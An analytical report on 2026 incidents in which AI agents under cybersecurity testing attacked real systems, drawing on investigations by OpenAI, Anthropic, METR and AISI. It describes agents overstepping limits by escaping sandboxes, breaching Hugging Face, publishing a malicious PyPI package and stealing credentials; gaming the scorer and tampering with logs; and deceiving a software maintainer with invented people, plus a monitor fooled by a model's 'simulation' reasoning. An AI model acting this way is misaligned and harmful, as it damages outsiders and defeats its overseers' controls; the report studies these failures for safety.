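In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It ran the agents in separate sandboxes (isolated computing environments) and reduced their usual safeguards. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They then compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. An unreleased research model, comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, was mainly responsible.

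The early explanation was that the agents were searching Hugging Face's datasets for solutions to the test, ExploitGym (Fortune, 2026). Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, then spent six days at OpenAI and published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) writes that the agents had a cheat for all of ExploitGym within four hours. The agents spent the following days trying to make the scorer accept their cheats, and also tried to tamper with logs.

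About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a board that OpenAI had not authorised, and about 700 joined the attack. The investigators concluded that the agents attacked to learn how the scorer worked, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

The break-in was therefore a harmful means to an end, but that end was close to reward tampering. Alexander's machine, which overwrites its count of cured cancers, needs nothing from outsiders until it needs more memory, whereas these agents attacked another company to learn about the program that graded their work.

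The agents had to exploit security flaws to get through barriers OpenAI had put up, so careless wording is a poor explanation for their actions. OpenAI calls those actions misaligned with the goals of the assigned tasks. CyberScoop reports that the behaviour had emerged more than two months earlier, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI (2026) maintains in its technical report that the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the intrusion as unsafe.

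The conclusion about motive depends on transcripts of what the agents wrote and did, and noze reports that 7 per cent of the transcripts examined were spoofed. The investigators worked on OpenAI's premises, and OpenAI could redact their report. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report says so.

### Whether Anthropic's models were mistaken

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations, in six of 141,006 test runs. The tasks were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a machine and retrieve hidden information. The instructions stated that the model was in a simulation with no internet access, but a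 misconfiguration had left the internet available. The instructions also set no limits on where the model could look.

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. In four runs it took credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for software in the Python language. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. The model used credentials from one of them, which belonged to a security company, to get further into that company's systems.
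- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

The break-ins were a means, because each model carried them out to try to get the flag. Most of the 15 infections were side effects, because Mythos 5 didn't use anything it got from them.

In July, Anthropic said these attacks happened mainly because the models had been misinformed about the internet and mistook real computers for fake ones. The company considered this closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In a later, much longer assessment, Anthropic partly retracted that explanation and added a fourth incident, from January 2026, which brought the total to seven runs. It concluded that it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed.

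Giving the machine in the oxygen example an accurate forecast would show whether it was mistaken or indifferent, and Anthropic tried a similar test on Mythos 5. Its researchers restarted the model from points in the original run and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

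The researchers also showed single pieces of that evidence to other copies of Mythos 5, without the preceding work. These copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. During the original run, the model had noted that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning that the model interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue.

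Neither indifference to outsiders nor a simple mistake fully explains what Mythos 5 did. It stopped when the evidence was unambiguous, which it would not have done if it cared nothing for outsiders, but it would have responded to good evidence sooner if it had simply been mistaken.

A false belief about permission better explains Opus 4.7's behaviour. The model recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. The research model first concluded that it had access to a replica of the entire internet, and stopped as soon as it realised its mistake. But it kept attacking in most reruns, so Anthropic thinks the model may have stopped the first time by luck.

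All these models ran without the anti-hacking filters that Anthropic puts on its released models. The company found that such filters would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. A monitor that read the models' reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model reasoned that nothing was real and the monitor accepted this. People who approve an AI's plans based on its own description of them could make the same mistake.

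### Attacks that nobody requested

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models. On 28 July 2026 its security team noticed unusual data leaving a hacking exercise, in which agents had to find protected data in a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations across 10 of 122 runs.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
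|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Even if the runs had been independent, 9 out of 43 would be compatible with a true rate of about 11 to 35 per cent. They were not, because one agent left accounts and instructions in public that later agents found and used. Most of the 19 actions were also part of one agent's sustained effort.

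That agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. It had apparently mistaken the project for part of the exercise, according to a diagram reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison. The deception was a means of getting the code approved, since the code was useless to the agent until then. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

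AISI had deliberately switched off the models' *cyber classifiers*, filters that block hacking, and had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. The instructions named the permitted networks and put several systems out of bounds but, as OpenAI points out, did not explain how the agents could use the internet. They also did not forbid deceiving people. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that the exercise had no permitted solution, but AISI observed the same conduct in some runs where the agent had everything it needed.

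The institute then used a simulation so that a model could misbehave without affecting anyone. It tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, again without the classifiers. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an attack on software outside the scope of the task in 29.2 per cent of runs. The rate was 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for the older GPT-5.5. Help Net Security does not state the number of runs.

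AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, but Astra still occasionally completed an attack. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* adds that the model justified the attack by claiming that it was harmless or that nothing prohibited it. Arguments of this kind make Arbital's lists of forbidden strategies hard to complete.

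Astra often asked for permission first, as a machine in an assistance game would. The reply was an automated instruction to use its best judgement, and Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even after noting that the reply was probably automatic. Asking gave no protection here because an automatic reply contains no information about what people want.

AISI warns that Astra may have behaved differently because it detected signs that it was in a simulation. AISI still considers it possible that the model would attempt such attacks outside one.

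### How the cases compare with the examples

These agents' behaviour most closely matches Russell's tumour-trial example. They used strangers' computers, accounts and trust because their tasks seemed to require them, much as Russell's machine uses people's bodies for its trials. In both cases, the people affected had not consented, and the task could have succeeded without harming them if a permitted route had been available.

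But unlike the machine in Russell's story, the agents in the hacking exercises had orders to attack something, and their error was to attack the wrong thing. A closer medical parallel would be a machine that is told to test drugs on simulated patients and starts giving them to real ones. Nobody told Russell's machine to make even a simulated person ill, so its crime departs much further from its instructions. Similarly, Anthropic considers conduct like the agents' unlikely in ordinary use because users do not normally tell Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

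In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier applies the term "genie behavior" to the AISI incident.

The comparison to a genie fits Astra's claim that nothing prohibited its attack, because a genie also exploits what a wish leaves out. It fits the Hugging Face intrusion less well, because a genie still grants the wish in some form, whereas those agents had turned their attention from the exercise to the program that scored it.

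None of the incidents resembles the killing example, in which the harm itself counts as success. Some resemble the oxygen example, but only faintly, such as the one in which bystanders' computers ran Mythos 5's package, because no agent used up something that everybody depends on.

The damage was also far smaller and easier to stop. Lemkin got his contacts back, PyPI's own security systems removed the package, and a maintainer rejected the malicious code. Some of the harm is permanent, because nobody can make stolen data secret again, but the victims were still able to investigate and repair the rest. AISI warns that several cases came close to causing worse harm, and that preventing it depended on human vigilance.

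The goals were also different. A flag in a hacking exercise has no public benefit that could have excused the break-ins. No agent in these cases had to choose between a great public good and somebody's safety, so we can't tell from them whether a model willing to attack a company for a test result would do worse for a cancer cure. It might have learned to be more careful with patients than with computers.

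### Frequency and competing explanations

Anthropic's six runs out of 141,006 amount to about one in 23,500. Its first search missed some transcripts, so it did not find the fourth incident. A wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts found no further cases of similar severity. But in Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 scenario, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30 per cent of the time, always after stating that the setting was simulated.

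These figures are compatible because they have different denominators. Most of the 141,006 runs gave the model no occasion to attack an outsider, whereas the recreated scenario always did. The overall rate is

P(harm) = P(occasion) × P(harm | occasion)

Suppose one task in 100,000 gives a model an occasion to do harm, and the model does harm on 30 per cent of those occasions. A million tasks a day would then produce three harmful acts a day. Tests can estimate how often a model does harm on such occasions, but nobody knows how often they arise in ordinary work, and case reports do not show it.

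Case reports also depend on someone noticing. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact by July had detected the intrusions on its own. On the other hand, the reports come largely from tests unusually likely to produce trouble, with difficult tasks, orders to attack and safeguards off. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler argued that two disclosures in nine days did not establish an industry pattern. More disclosures followed, and in September Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal and accessed files that were not public. The later cases make the conduct harder to dismiss as a freak event, but they still don't show how often it happens.

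The ranking of models changes from test to test. In OpenAI's own evaluation, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48 per cent of the time and Astra never did, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. In AISI's simulation, Astra did worse than Sol.

Skill may account for part of AISI's result, because a model has to be good at hacking to complete an attack. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, December 2026) reported that Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into a well-defended simulated network in every completed run, while Sol had failed every time. AISI had asked for those attacks, so the test measured ability rather than obedience, but it suggests that when a newer model ignores its limits, it is more likely to succeed than an older one.

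Poor set-up is the simplest explanation for much of this conduct. Anthropic gave its models false information about the internet, and AISI gave some agents a task that looked impossible. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened on properly isolated networks. Poor set-up explains less of the Hugging Face intrusion, in which the agents broke through the isolation, and less of Astra's attacks under the narrower instructions.

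Another explanation is that training rewards models for finishing tasks and so teaches them to treat limits as obstacles. One of the Hugging Face investigators wrote about the attack on the blog Planned Obsolescence, and a reader replied that the system may have been trying very hard to complete its task. On that view, it hid information and influenced the evaluator only because doing so helped it finish. This explanation resembles Russell's account of a machine that pursues a fixed objective, but it attributes the problem to training rather than to the wording of a request.

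The direct evidence for this is mixed. Anthropic found biased reasoning in transcripts from its training runs, but it did not become more common as training went on, which suggests that the training did not directly reward it. Adding more exercises meant to teach good conduct made it rarer. The company found no single root cause. The Decoder reports that METR wants outside investigators to find out whether particular training runs reinforced such behaviour and whether a developer's planned remedies would address the cause. Better isolation could prevent the next break-in even if neither question is answered, because it works whether the agent is mistaken, reckless or badly instructed.
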